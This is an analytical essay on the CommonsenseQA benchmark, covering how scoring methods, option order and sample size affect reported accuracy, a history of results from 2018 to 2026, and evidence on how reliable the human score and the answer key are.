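Gu and colleagues used 15 open models to compare these rules on CommonsenseQA. In the table, *P*(option | question) is the probability of the option's text after the question.

| Rule | Score for each option | Average of 15 models | Llama 3 8B | OLMo-7B-0424 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No normalisation | ln *P*(option \| question) | 66.6% | 72.0% | 71.6% |
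| By tokens | the same, divided by the number of tokens | 65.3% | 73.5% | 59.0% |
| By characters | the same, divided by the number of characters | 67.6% | 74.2% | 63.5% |
| Against "Answer:" alone | ln [*P*(option \| question) / *P*(option \| "Answer:")] | 68.4% | 69.9% | 70.4% |

The averages are close, but the effect on a single model can be large. OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lost 12.6 points when the rule changed from no normalisation to normalising by tokens. Gu and colleagues recommend the comparison with "Answer:" for CommonsenseQA because the benchmark's options often contain unexpected words. That rule gave eight of the 15 models their highest score, but it gave Llama 3 8B its lowest.

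*VarBench* reports another figure for Llama 3 8B, 71.1%. This comes from scoring the text of the options, with seven worked examples in the prompt where Gu and colleagues used five.

### Scoring the letter

The tester can instead show the model all five options, labelled A to E, and compare the probabilities of the five letters. This is closer to how a person takes the test. It also lets the model weigh the options against each other, which matters on CommonsenseQA because a distractor such as "own home" can be true but less specific than the intended answer.

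Small or early models often can't connect a letter to the option beside it. The table gives some of Gu and colleagues' CommonsenseQA results, in which option text is scored by its probability after the question relative to its probability after "Answer:" alone.

| Model | Option text | Option letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | 50.9% | 21.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 73.4% | 20.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 74.2% | 59.2% |
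| Mistral 7B | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 70.4% | 85.8% |

Falcon-7B scored 73.4% on option text but no better than guessing on letters, so its letter score doesn't measure its common sense. The two methods also rank models differently. Falcon-7B beats Llama 3 8B on option text but trails it by more than 50 points on letters.

In the last row, OLMo-7B-0424 beat the much larger Llama 3 70B on letters, although it trailed that model on all nine of the other tests that Gu and colleagues ran. This may be because OLMo's training text included material very similar to this benchmark.

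Gu and colleagues recommend running both methods and reporting the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which introduces the OLMo 2 models, follows this rule. The rule is a reasonable way to compare weak and strong models on one scale, but it can hide a change of method. Under this rule, Llama 2 7B gets 74.2% from option text and Llama 3 8B gets 73.9% from letters, so a table of only the final scores would make the newer model look slightly worse.

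### Reading a written answer

Many companies don't let outsiders see the probabilities their models assign, which is why *VarBench* has no CommonsenseQA scores for GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. For such models, the tester asks for a written answer and uses a program to find the chosen letter in it.

EvalScope's standard prompt has no worked examples and requires the model's entire reply to be "ANSWER:" followed by a letter. This makes the reply easy to read but stops the model from writing out its reasoning, except in a separate hidden step. Two testers who both report a "zero-shot" score (one without worked examples) may therefore have allowed very different amounts of reasoning.

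Some replies will have no readable answer, perhaps because the model hit a length limit or replied in its own words. The tester can count these as wrong or leave them out. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, calculated accuracy both ways on two other multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The two figures were nearly identical for most methods but differed widely for some in which the model answered freely and a program matched its words to the options.

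### Option order and worked examples

The order of labelled options can affect a model's answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks and found that the models tend to prefer certain letters. They traced this mainly to the models giving some letters a higher probability regardless of the options' content.

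The recent evidence on option order comes from MMLU and ARC-Challenge rather than CommonsenseQA. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each model on MMLU four times, with the correct answer always at A in the first run, B in the second, and so on. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions.

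| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally steadier, although GPT-5.2 was least steady when given worked reasoning examples. Li and colleagues found that models with a built-in thinking mode had almost no position bias. The gaps are worst cases, because an ordinary test spreads the correct answers over the letters, so a preference for B helps on some questions and hurts on others.

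This averaging can hide a lot of instability on individual questions. Hanna and Feng rotated the options through all four positions and measured how many questions had a model's answer change at least once. On MMLU, the figures were 55% for Llama 3.1 8B, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20% for GPT-4.1 mini. On ARC-Challenge, where scores were higher, they were 30%, 8% and 6%.

A tester could run CommonsenseQA with all five rotations of the answer choices (6,105 prompts) and average the accuracy. A majority vote over the rotations often raises the score, but it is a different measurement because it gives the model five attempts at each question.

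The worked examples matter too. Qwen3-1.7B became far more sensitive to position when Li and colleagues added five direct-answer examples. Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven spread of correct letters among the examples could cause this kind of effect. Gu and colleagues chose their examples by hand to balance the letters. On three other multiple-choice tests, they then made small changes to the prompt's wording, replaced three of the five examples, and did both at once. The average over the four set-ups was never more than 1.4 points from the original score. Sensible changes to the prompt therefore seem to matter much less than the choice between option text and letters.

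### Sampling error

Even with a fixed method, a score depends partly on which questions are in the set. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the set has *n* questions, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy.

For a score of 87% on the development set, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,221), or 0.96 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points either way. Some testers save money by running only a sample of the questions, which widens the margin.

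| Accuracy | Margin on 1,221 questions | Margin on 200 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | ±2.8 points | ±6.9 points |
| 70% | ±2.6 points | ±6.4 points |
| 87% | ±1.9 points | ±4.7 points |
| 90% | ±1.7 points | ±4.2 points |

If the 200 questions are a random sample of the development set, and the tester only wants to estimate the model's score on the whole set, the margin at 87% is a little smaller, about 4.3 points. With either margin, 200 questions are too few to distinguish a model at 87% from one at 90%.

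Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than these margins suggest, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose two models score 87% and 89% on the development set, a difference of about 24 questions. If exactly one of them is right on 100 questions, the split is about 62 to 38, which would be unusual by chance. If that number is 200, the split is about 112 to 88, which could easily be luck. Hanna and Feng use McNemar's test, a standard test for such splits, and correct for making many comparisons. The test requires each model's answer to each question, so publishing those answers is more useful than publishing a margin.

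The formula also treats the questions as independent. Many CommonsenseQA questions come in related sets, and ten people wrote most of the questions, so the uncertainty about how a model would do on other writers' questions is larger than the margin. The margin doesn't cover the choice of scoring method either. Llama 3 8B's scores differed by up to 4.3 points between scoring methods, more than the margin of about 2.5 points at that accuracy.

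### What a report needs to state

To make a CommonsenseQA score comparable with others, a report should state:

- the dataset version, the split, and whether the score comes from the development set, the hidden test set or the in-house test set
- the number of questions, and how the tester chose them if it was not the full set
- the exact model, whether it trained on the benchmark's questions, and any choices the tester made using the development set
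- the full prompt, including any worked examples and whether the model could reason before answering
- how the tester read the answer: option text (with the normalisation rule), option letter or written reply (with the treatment of unreadable ones)
- whether the options stayed in their original order

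## Results from 2018 to 2026

The best score on CommonsenseQA rose from 55.9% in 2018 to 89.4% in 2021. Since then, the strongest models have mostly scored between the mid-80s and the low 90s.

The table below lists the main steps, with approximate years. The 2018 scores are from Talmor and colleagues. The 2019 to 2021 scores are from Xu and colleagues, who list both development-set scores and hidden-test results from the official leaderboard. The 2022 scores are from two papers on prompting, by Wei and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*) and by Wang, Wei and colleagues (*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*). The 2024 scores are from Sprague, Yin and colleagues (*To CoT or Not to CoT?*), who tested 14 models. The 2026 scores are from Duan, Lin and colleagues (*General Decision Models*), who tested 25 model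 configurations on 200 of the questions.

Wang and colleagues say that they used the development set. The other papers on prompted models almost certainly did the same, because the test answers are unpublished.

| Year | Model | Method | Split | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | no training on the benchmark | hidden test | 22.3% |
| 2018 | Averaged word vectors built with ConceptNet | no training on the benchmark | hidden test | 29.1% |
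| 2018 | GPT | fine-tuned | hidden test | 45.5% |
| 2018 | BERT-large | fine-tuned | hidden test | 55.9% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | fine-tuned | hidden test | 72.1% |
| 2019 | T5 | fine-tuned | hidden test | 78.1% |
| 2020 | UnifiedQA | fine-tuned | hidden test | 79.1% |
| 2021 | DEKCOR | fine-tuned, several models voting | hidden test | 83.3% |
| 2021 | KEAR | fine-tuned, best single model | hidden test | 86.1% |
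| 2021 | KEAR | fine-tuned, 39 models voting | hidden test | 89.4% |
| 2021 | GPT-3 | fine-tuned | development | 73.0% |
| 2021 | DeBERTaV3-large | fine-tuned | development | 84.6% |
| 2021 | KEAR | fine-tuned, best single model | development | 91.2% |
| 2022 | PaLM 540B | prompted with examples, direct answer | development | 78.1% |
| 2022 | GPT-3 (later version) | prompted with examples, direct answer | development | 79.5% |
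| 2022 | Codex | prompted with examples, direct answer | development | 82.3% |
| 2022 | Codex | prompted with examples, vote over 40 reasoned answers | development | 81.5% |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted without examples, direct answer | development | 84.3% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | prompted without examples, direct answer | development | 84.4% |
| 2024 | Qwen 2 72B | prompted without examples, direct answer | development | 87.3% |
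| 2024 | GPT-4o | prompted without examples, direct answer | development | 87.3% |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | prompted, no reasoning | 200 questions | 86.5% |
| 2026 | Jev | decision model, no reasoning | 200 questions | 89.0% |
| 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | prompted, with reasoning | 200 questions | 90.5% |
| 2026 | SII-Decision-27B | decision model, no reasoning | 200 questions | 91.0% |

### Which rows can be compared

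In the table, Codex's 2022 score is seven points below KEAR's 2021 score, but the two were tested on different questions. KEAR's 89.4% comes from 39 models that trained on the benchmark's questions and took the hidden test. Codex was a single model that was given a few worked examples and took the development set. On the development set, KEAR's 39 models scored 93.4%, 11 points above Codex. That gap reflects KEAR's training on nearly 9,800 similar questions as well as any difference between the models.

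These groups of rows can be compared with reasonable confidence:

- The single fine-tuned models on the hidden test, which are GPT, BERT-large, RoBERTa, T5, UnifiedQA and the 86.1% version of KEAR. DEKCOR belongs here only with its single-model score of 80.7%.
- The three direct-answer rows from 2022, because Wei and colleagues gave every model the same examples.
- The four rows from 2024, which Sprague and colleagues produced with similar prompts.
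- The four rows from 2026, though only large gaps mean much on 200 questions. SII-Decision-27B beat GPT-6 Sol by nine questions, which could be luck.

The two GPT-3 rows are for different versions of the model, so they don't show that prompting works better than fine-tuning. Rows from before 2026 aren't directly comparable with 2026 rows, because even a stable model could score four points higher or lower on a sample of 200.

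### 2018: word vectors, GPT and BERT

The weakest method in the table averages the word vectors of the question and of each option, then picks the option most similar to the question. With GloVe vectors, which are trained on ordinary text, it scored 22.3%, barely above guessing. Vectors built with ConceptNet raised this to 29.1%, though the benchmark's options also come from ConceptNet.

Training on the questions helped older models only a little. The best of them, ESIM, reached 34.1%. GPT and BERT-large did much better because they were already trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. Talmor and colleagues kept the older models' word representations fixed during training, which they suspect is why better representations didn't help ESIM much.

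"CommonsenseQA: A Question Answering Challenge for Commonsense Knowledge" also estimates how much more data might help. It reports BERT-large's accuracy on the development set after training on different amounts of data, taking the best of three runs for each amount. Extending that curve gives a projected accuracy of about 75% with 100,000 training questions, roughly ten times the number available. BERT-large scored about 62% with the available data, so the projection implies a gain of a little under four points for each doubling.

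At $0.33 per question, 100,000 training questions would have cost about $33,000, and BERT-large's projected score of 75% would still have been about 14 points below the human score. The 75% is a rough guess because the projection extends far beyond the data behind it. The projection also assumed that the model would stay the same. Soon afterwards, RoBERTa-large scored 76.7% on the development set using the original training questions.

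### 2019 to 2021: better pretraining, then added knowledge

The largest gain among fine-tuned models on the hidden test is the 16 points from BERT-large to RoBERTa. RoBERTa has essentially the same design as BERT, but Facebook trained it longer, on about ten times as much text. Both models then trained on the same CommonsenseQA questions, so most of the gain must have come from what RoBERTa learned beforehand. Training on more text evidently taught the model more everyday facts despite reporting bias.

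T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), raised the score by six points. UnifiedQA, which is T5 with further training on other question-answering datasets, raised it by one more.

Size alone was a poor guide to accuracy in this period. Xu and colleagues list several fine-tuned models on the development set:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
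| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 73.0% |
| ELECTRA-base | 110 million | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 76.7% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 million | 81.2% |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 83.5% |
| DeBERTa-xxlarge | 1.5 billion | 83.8% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 418 million | 84.6% |

DeBERTaV3-large beat GPT-3 by almost 12 points with about 1/400 of its parameters. Xu and colleagues note that models that did well on general language-understanding tests also tended to do well on CommonsenseQA. GPT-3 had the lowest score in this list on one such test, MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

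The final gains before 2022 came from systems that gave the model extra text with each question. DEKCOR supplied ConceptNet entries and dictionary definitions. KEAR added a search through training questions. For the question "What is a treat that your dog will enjoy?", whose correct answer was "bone", KEAR also gave the model the training question "What do dogs like to eat?" and its answer, "bones".

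Xu and colleagues tested each addition to DeBERTaV3-large separately. Dictionary definitions raised its development score from 84.6% to 85.1%, ConceptNet entries raised it to 86.7%, and similar training questions raised it to 87.1%. All three together raised it to 91.2%. The ConceptNet gain may partly come from ruling out distractors that aren't in the graph, and the training-question gain may partly come from repetition within the dataset. Neither gain is therefore clear evidence of better common sense.

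KEAR's 89.4% on the hidden test was half a point above the 88.9% that Talmor and colleagues had measured for people. Microsoft announced in *Azure AI milestone* that the system had outperformed people on the same questions. Half a point is about six of the 1,140 test questions, well within the margin of error for KEAR's score alone. It's fairer to say that KEAR used a vote among 39 models to match the human figure. The best single KEAR model scored nearly three points lower.

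### 2022: models that had not trained on the questions

Wei and colleagues drew their worked examples at random from the training set and did no fine-tuning. When the models answered directly, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 78.1%. A newer version of GPT-3 scored 79.5%, and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, scored 82.3%. With a few examples, Codex came close to the 83.5% that T5-11B reached after fine-tuning on the whole training set.

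These results depended heavily on model size. PaLM scored 19.8% with 8 billion parameters, 65.4% with 62 billion and 78.1% with 540 billion. The lowest scores probably understate what the small models had learned, because small models often fail to match letters to options or to give a readable answer. GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters scored 12.0%, well below random guessing, which suggests that many of its answers were unusable rather than wrong.

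Scores also differed between models of the same reported size. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of Codex, which they describe as each having 175 billion parameters. When the models gave one reasoned answer per question, the earlier version scored 46.6% and the later one 79.0%. The difference presumably comes from how OpenAI trained them.

Wang and colleagues then had each model answer each question 40 times, with reasoning, and took the most common answer. The later Codex rose only from 79.0% to 81.5%, still no better than its direct-answer score from Wei and colleagues, and PaLM rose from 79.0% to 80.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same method added almost 18 points to both models. Voting helps when a model's mistakes are scattered, but much less when the model keeps choosing the same wrong option or when the answer key differs from the model's usual choice.

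### 2024: similar scores from very different models

Sprague and colleagues gave the models no examples and asked them to answer immediately. GPT-4o and Qwen 2 72B, an open model from Alibaba, both scored 87.3%. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored three points lower.

The same paper also reports scores on MMLU-Pro, a much harder test of knowledge and reasoning. Comparing the two sets of scores shows that CommonsenseQA now does little to separate strong models. Both columns give scores for direct answers without examples.

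| Model | CommonsenseQA | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 87.3% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.9% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.1% | 42.7% |

The seven models' scores span about 7 points on CommonsenseQA and about 15 on MMLU-Pro, and the rankings are quite different. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the best MMLU-Pro score in the table but is second from last on CommonsenseQA. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, is less than 3 points behind it on CommonsenseQA but almost 15 behind on MMLU-Pro. The two benchmarks measure different things, so Qwen 2 72B could have better everyday knowledge than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its three-point lead on CommonsenseQA is weak evidence for that, though, because changing the scoring method alone can move a model's score by more.

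Small models improved the most in these years. In 2022, PaLM 8B scored no better than guessing. In the 2024 tests, Llama 2 7B, from 2023, scored 54.6%, Mistral 7B 68.0%, Llama 3.1 8B 74.9% and Qwen 2 7B 79.0%. Some of the rise since PaLM 8B must come from models getting better at following the multiple-choice format, but the later gains are probably too large for that to explain them fully.

*VarBench* reports a score of 87.8% for OpenChat 3.5, one of a group of open models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. That is slightly above GPT-4o's score in the other paper. Llama 3 Instruct 8B scored 76.3% in the same experiment, 11.5 points below OpenChat, but the gap between the two models was only 3 points on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. OpenChat may therefore have trained on CommonsenseQA questions or very similar ones.

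### 2026: decision models and GPT-6

The most recent scores come from a benchmark that Duan and colleagues assembled from 36 datasets, with at most 200 questions from each subtask. They focused mainly on "general decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Jev, a commercial model of this kind from TypeSafe AI, scored 89.0% on the CommonsenseQA sample.

Duan and colleagues built the decision model SII-Decision-27B from the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They had Qwen3.8-27B reason about each training question, then trained it to give the same answers without reasoning first. On 200 CommonsenseQA questions, the original model scored 84.5% without reasoning and 90.5% with it. SII-Decision-27B scored 91.0% without writing out any reasoning. That is only one more correct answer than the original model got with reasoning, so there is no real difference between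 them.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both scored 86.5% without reasoning. With reasoning, the open models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 85.5% and 85.0%. The smallest systems still scored much lower. Kev-0.8B, a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters, got 56.5%, about the same as BERT-large in 2018.

### The plateau

The highest development-set score in this history is still KEAR's 93.4% from 2021, and the best score in 2026 is about the same as that of KEAR's best single model. Unlike KEAR, the more recent models are general models that were not fine-tuned on the benchmark's own questions, so roughly matching its single-model score is an improvement.

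OpenAI's models are the clearest example. GPT-4o scored 87.3% in 2024, and the two GPT-6 models scored 86.5% two years later. The prompts and the number of questions differ, so the small drop is not evidence of a decline, but a large improvement would have been visible even on 200 questions. GPT-6 Luna was the most accurate of the 25 configurations across all of Duan and colleagues' classification questions. On the legal questions in DISC-Law-Multi, GPT-6 Sol scored 70.0% and Qwen3.8-27B 35.5%, both without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, the same two models differed by two points, or four questions.

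Scores on harder tests rose much faster over the same years. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues list a best earlier result of 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model to check its answers. Codex reached 78.0% in 2022 with the 40-answer vote. By 2024, GPT-4o solved 73.3% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, when it reasoned before answering.

When very different models get similar scores on a benchmark, the scores can't show whether the models' common sense is still improving. The remaining errors could come from hard questions, or from flawed ones where the answer key is wrong or another option is just as good. If many come from flawed questions, a model with better judgement would gain little and might even lose points.

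The 2026 figures also leave out some of the strongest models. Duan and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini model, and they ran both GPT-6 models without reasoning. The best systems might score a few points above 91%.

### Whether laboratories still report the score

In June 2024, *VarBench* described CommonsenseQA as a test on which developers reported scores for many popular models, including LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma. The Allen Institute for AI still included it in its 2025 paper on the OLMo 2 models. Developers of open models were using it well after top scores had levelled off, which makes sense because it can still distinguish small models and track a model's progress during training.

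It is less clear whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still report CommonsenseQA scores for their leading models. LLM Stats, a website that tracks model scores, lists only one model for the benchmark, Mistral NeMo Instruct at 70.4%. This suggests that few laboratories publish the score, but the site also lacks the 2024 scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a missing entry is weak evidence. Researchers outside the company that built the model produced every GPT and Claude score in the history above. Among the scores there for leading commercial laboratories' prompted models, only PaLM's 2022 result came from the laboratory's own researchers.

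My best guess is that the leading laboratories have largely dropped the test from their headline results, though nothing here settles it.

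## Checking the answer key and the human score

Since 2021, the best scores on CommonsenseQA have stayed close to the 88.9% that Talmor and colleagues measured for people. Models may have caught up with people, or the answer key may be wrong so often that nobody who answers sensibly can score much higher. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know how reliable the human figure and the answer key are.

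### The human score

Talmor and colleagues drew 100 questions at random and collected answers to each from five crowd workers. The workers had not written any of the questions and did not have to pass a qualifying test. The human answer to each question was the majority vote, which matched the key 88.9% of the time.

The paper doesn't explain how the human score on 100 questions could be 88.9% rather than a whole number of percentage points. One question may have been dropped, perhaps because of a tied vote, since 88 out of 99 is 88.9%.

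The standard error is √(0.889 × 0.111 / 100), or 3.1 points, so the 95% margin is about 6 points either way. The same method applied to the whole dataset could therefore have given anything from about 83% to 95%.

A majority vote also overstates how well one person does, because voting cancels out individual mistakes. Suppose each of the five workers independently picks the correct answer with probability *p*. The probability that at least three do so is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. When *p* is 74%, this is 89%, so five people who each scored 74% could have produced the published figure.

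Real workers don't make their mistakes independently. If a question is misleading, several of them will probably choose the same wrong option, and voting won't help. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, one person would score the same as the group, so one person's accuracy was probably between 74% and 89%.

Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, provide some evidence on where in that range it lies. They took 500 questions from CoS-E, a dataset that adds written explanations to CommonsenseQA questions, and had six people answer each one. All six chose the same answer on only 161 questions (32%).

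All six people would agree this often if each had about an 83% chance of answering any question correctly, since 0.83⁶ is about 0.33. Their true average accuracy would be lower than 83% because questions vary in difficulty, and lower still if the six sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. The 83% figure is a rough upper bound, because it assumes that the six were about equally accurate, and careless answers would also reduce agreement.

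### The 2021 claim of human parity

Xu and colleagues wrote that KEAR had surpassed human performance for the first time, but its half-point lead over the human score is only about six test questions.

KEAR's score has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, and the human score has a margin of about 6. The margin on the difference is a little over 6 points, so KEAR could be anywhere from 6 points worse than people to 7 points better. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the human score. Even if people had answered all 1,140 test questions, the margin on the difference would have been about 2.6 points, five times the gap between the two scores.

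Microsoft's announcement said KEAR and people were compared on the same questions, but the people answered only 100. Talmor and colleagues don't say which part of the dataset those 100 came from, so KEAR may not have answered any of them.

Xu and colleagues do label the human score as an "ensemble" of five workers, and comparing one vote with another is reasonable. But they don't compare a single model with a single person. KEAR's best single model scored 86.1%. If one person typically scores below 83%, as the agreement figures suggest, that model may already have beaten a typical person in 2021. The evidence that KEAR's 39-model ensemble beat the five-person vote is much weaker.

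### Rating each option on its own

The human score depends on the answer key, because people lose a point whenever they disagree with it. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the key in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024). They argued that the correct answer to a commonsense question should be the option that people find most plausible, and that an option's plausibility shouldn't depend on the other options, so people can rate each one separately.

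For "Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning", researchers drew 125 questions at random from the CommonsenseQA development set and paired each question with each of its five options separately. Five people rated each pair from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), which gave 3,125 ratings. Nobody rated more than one option from the same question, so the raters couldn't compare the options. All the raters lived in the United States, had English as their primary language and held at least an undergraduate degree.

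The answers in the key had an average rating of 4.23. The top-rated option in each question averaged 4.33, and the runner-up averaged 3.23. So people usually found the answer in the key likely, and usually clearly more likely than the other options. But in 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%), the top-rated option was not the answer in the key. Palta and colleagues call these questions "plausibly problematic".

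The margin of error on that share is about 7 points, so the rate for the whole development set is probably between 15% and 30%. Palta and colleagues ran the same procedure on Social IQa, a test about social situations, and also got 22.4%.

They say the method is too expensive for a whole dataset. They spent $1,052 on 250 questions, including a second round of answers described below. At that rate, the full development set would cost a little over $5,000, about as much as the benchmark's creators spent writing all the questions.

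### What was wrong with the flagged questions

Palta and colleagues then read all 28 flagged questions and labelled their faults, using more than one label where necessary. The table gives one of their CommonsenseQA examples for each label.

| Label | What the question asks | Options | Their explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | what you might do plenty of when watching a film with friends | see what happens, enjoy stories, pass time, have fun, interesting | Three of the options are acceptable |
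| Mismatch between question and options | in which regions of a town you would have found a dime store | commercial building, old movie, small neighborhood, past, mall | "Old movie" and "past" are not regions of a town |
| Incoherent question | what a flower's neighbor did when the flower grew tall to compete for sunlight | blossom, park, open, cast shadow, vase | It is unclear who the neighbor is |
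| No good option | what a person would need to do if their captain died at sea | cross street, have a party, experience life, cross road, man crew | No option suits the question |
| No prominent issue | what people are likely to do after an unexpected decent outcome | kill each other, thank god, experience pain, hatred, talk to each other | None |

Ambiguity and mismatches were the most common faults, and ambiguity does more damage. In the film question, a model with perfect common sense still has to guess which of three good answers the writer meant. In the dime store question, "old movie" and "past" are strange but easy to rule out, so the mismatch alone doesn't make the key wrong. Both options probably come from ConceptNet location entries written by people who meant that dime stores belong to an earlier time.

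For comparison, Palta and colleagues read 28 random questions that their method had not flagged, and found no prominent issue in the vast majority. This supports the method, although they don't say whether the readers knew which questions had been flagged. Readers who knew would be more likely to find faults in the flagged ones.

### GPT-4 and people on the flagged questions

Palta and colleagues also gave the complete questions, with all five options, to new groups of people and to nine language models. Five people answered each question, and five more answered it if no option led by at least two votes. The prompts for the models began with ten worked examples.

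The published percentages fit a total of 115 questions, 27 of them flagged. The ten questions outside that total were presumably the worked examples. The counts below are calculated from the percentages, and the half-point in the human score probably comes from a tied vote.

| | Flagged (27 questions) | Not flagged (88 questions) | All 115 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 16 (59.3%) | 81 (92.0%) | 97 (84.3%) |
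| People, by vote | 19 (70.4%) | 81.5 (92.6%) | 100.5 (87.4%) |

Each overall score is the average of the scores on flagged and unflagged questions, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Flagged questions make up 23.5% of the total, so GPT-4's overall score is 0.235 × 59.3 + 0.765 × 92.0, or 84.3. The same calculation gives 87.4 for people.

On the unflagged questions, GPT-4 and people were half a question apart. Almost all of the 3-point gap between them comes from the flagged questions, where people matched the key on three more than GPT-4 did. A gap of three questions out of 27 could easily be due to chance.

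Palta and colleagues conclude that the flagged questions lower models' scores more than people's. This holds for GPT-4, which scored 33 points lower on them than on the other questions, compared with 22 points lower for people. But the average for the nine models fell 19 points, from 82.8% on the other questions to 63.4% on the flagged ones. Yi 9B, a small open model, matched the answer key on 74.1% of the flagged questions, more often than people did.

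The 87.4% is also a second measurement of human performance and agrees well with the first. Pooling the two samples gives about 88% on 215 questions, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The pooled figure is approximate because the two studies recruited different kinds of people and counted votes differently.

### The 29 faulty questions listed by VarBench

*VarBench* lists 29 faulty questions, or 2.4% of the 1,221 in the development set. Some have plainly wrong answer keys. One question asks what you need to wear when hiking, and the keyed answer is "shin splints", which is an injury. Another says that the current in some wires was high and asks what the wires might have too much of. The keyed answer is "resistance", but higher resistance lowers the current.

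In three questions, the correct answer is listed twice, but only one copy counts as correct. In one of them, a doctor calls a recovered patient "healthy", and two of the options are "healthy". A model that has to answer with a letter can only guess which one is marked correct.

Other questions have near-duplicate answer choices. One asks what God will never do according to religion, with "judge people" as the correct answer and "judge men" as a distractor. A different question asks where you may be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop, with "Iowa" as the correct answer in the key and "town" as a distractor.

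Several entries are only spelling mistakes, such as "bieifcase" for "briefcase" in a question about an x-ray machine. The answer, "airport", is still obvious, so this mistake probably doesn't lower a strong model's score.

At least one question on the *VarBench* list is probably not faulty. It asks what a self-referential book by Kramer might be about, and the correct answer is "coffee table". *VarBench* calls the connection unclear. In the sitcom *Seinfeld*, a character called Kramer publishes a coffee table book about coffee tables, so the key is right, although the question tests television trivia more than common sense.

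### Why the two rates differ

The plausibility study's rate of 22.4% is more than nine times the 2.4% from *VarBench*. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, but the two teams counted different things.

The *VarBench* experts were checking new answer options that a language model had generated, and they noted problems with the original questions only along the way. They also worked from options already sorted into correct and incorrect. Under these conditions they could easily miss a question with a distractor as defensible as its key, so 2.4% is best read as a minimum for conspicuous faults.

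Palta and colleagues collected ratings for every question in their sample and flagged any question where the top-rated option wasn't the one in the key, however small the difference. With only five ratings per option, some flags will be due to chance. If individual ratings of an option have a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A rival that is truly half a point less plausible than the correct answer will then get the higher average about one time in five.

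The share of faulty questions in HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the best ending for a short text, also depends on what counts as a fault. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all 10,042 of its validation questions. According to these labels, the key had the wrong best answer in 1.1% of the questions, and 8.0% had several correct options. If implausible wrong options also count as a fault, at least 85.1% of the questions are faulty.

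Faults in a benchmark can also affect comparisons between models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. Across the benchmarks, models scored lower on questions that broke several rules, and removing questions with errors changed the models' rankings by more than chance would. However, the best automatic judges agreed with human labels only about 81% of the time, and a judge that always answered "no error" would have agreed 74% of the time.

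### The case for the key

The plausibility study provides the strongest evidence for the key. When new people saw all five options, their majority vote matched the key on over 87% of the questions and on about 70% of the flagged ones.

The top-rated option matched people's majority vote on only 77.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions, almost the same as its 77.6% match with the key. A mismatch with the ratings doesn't prove that an answer in the key is wrong, because by that standard the majority vote would be wrong about as often.

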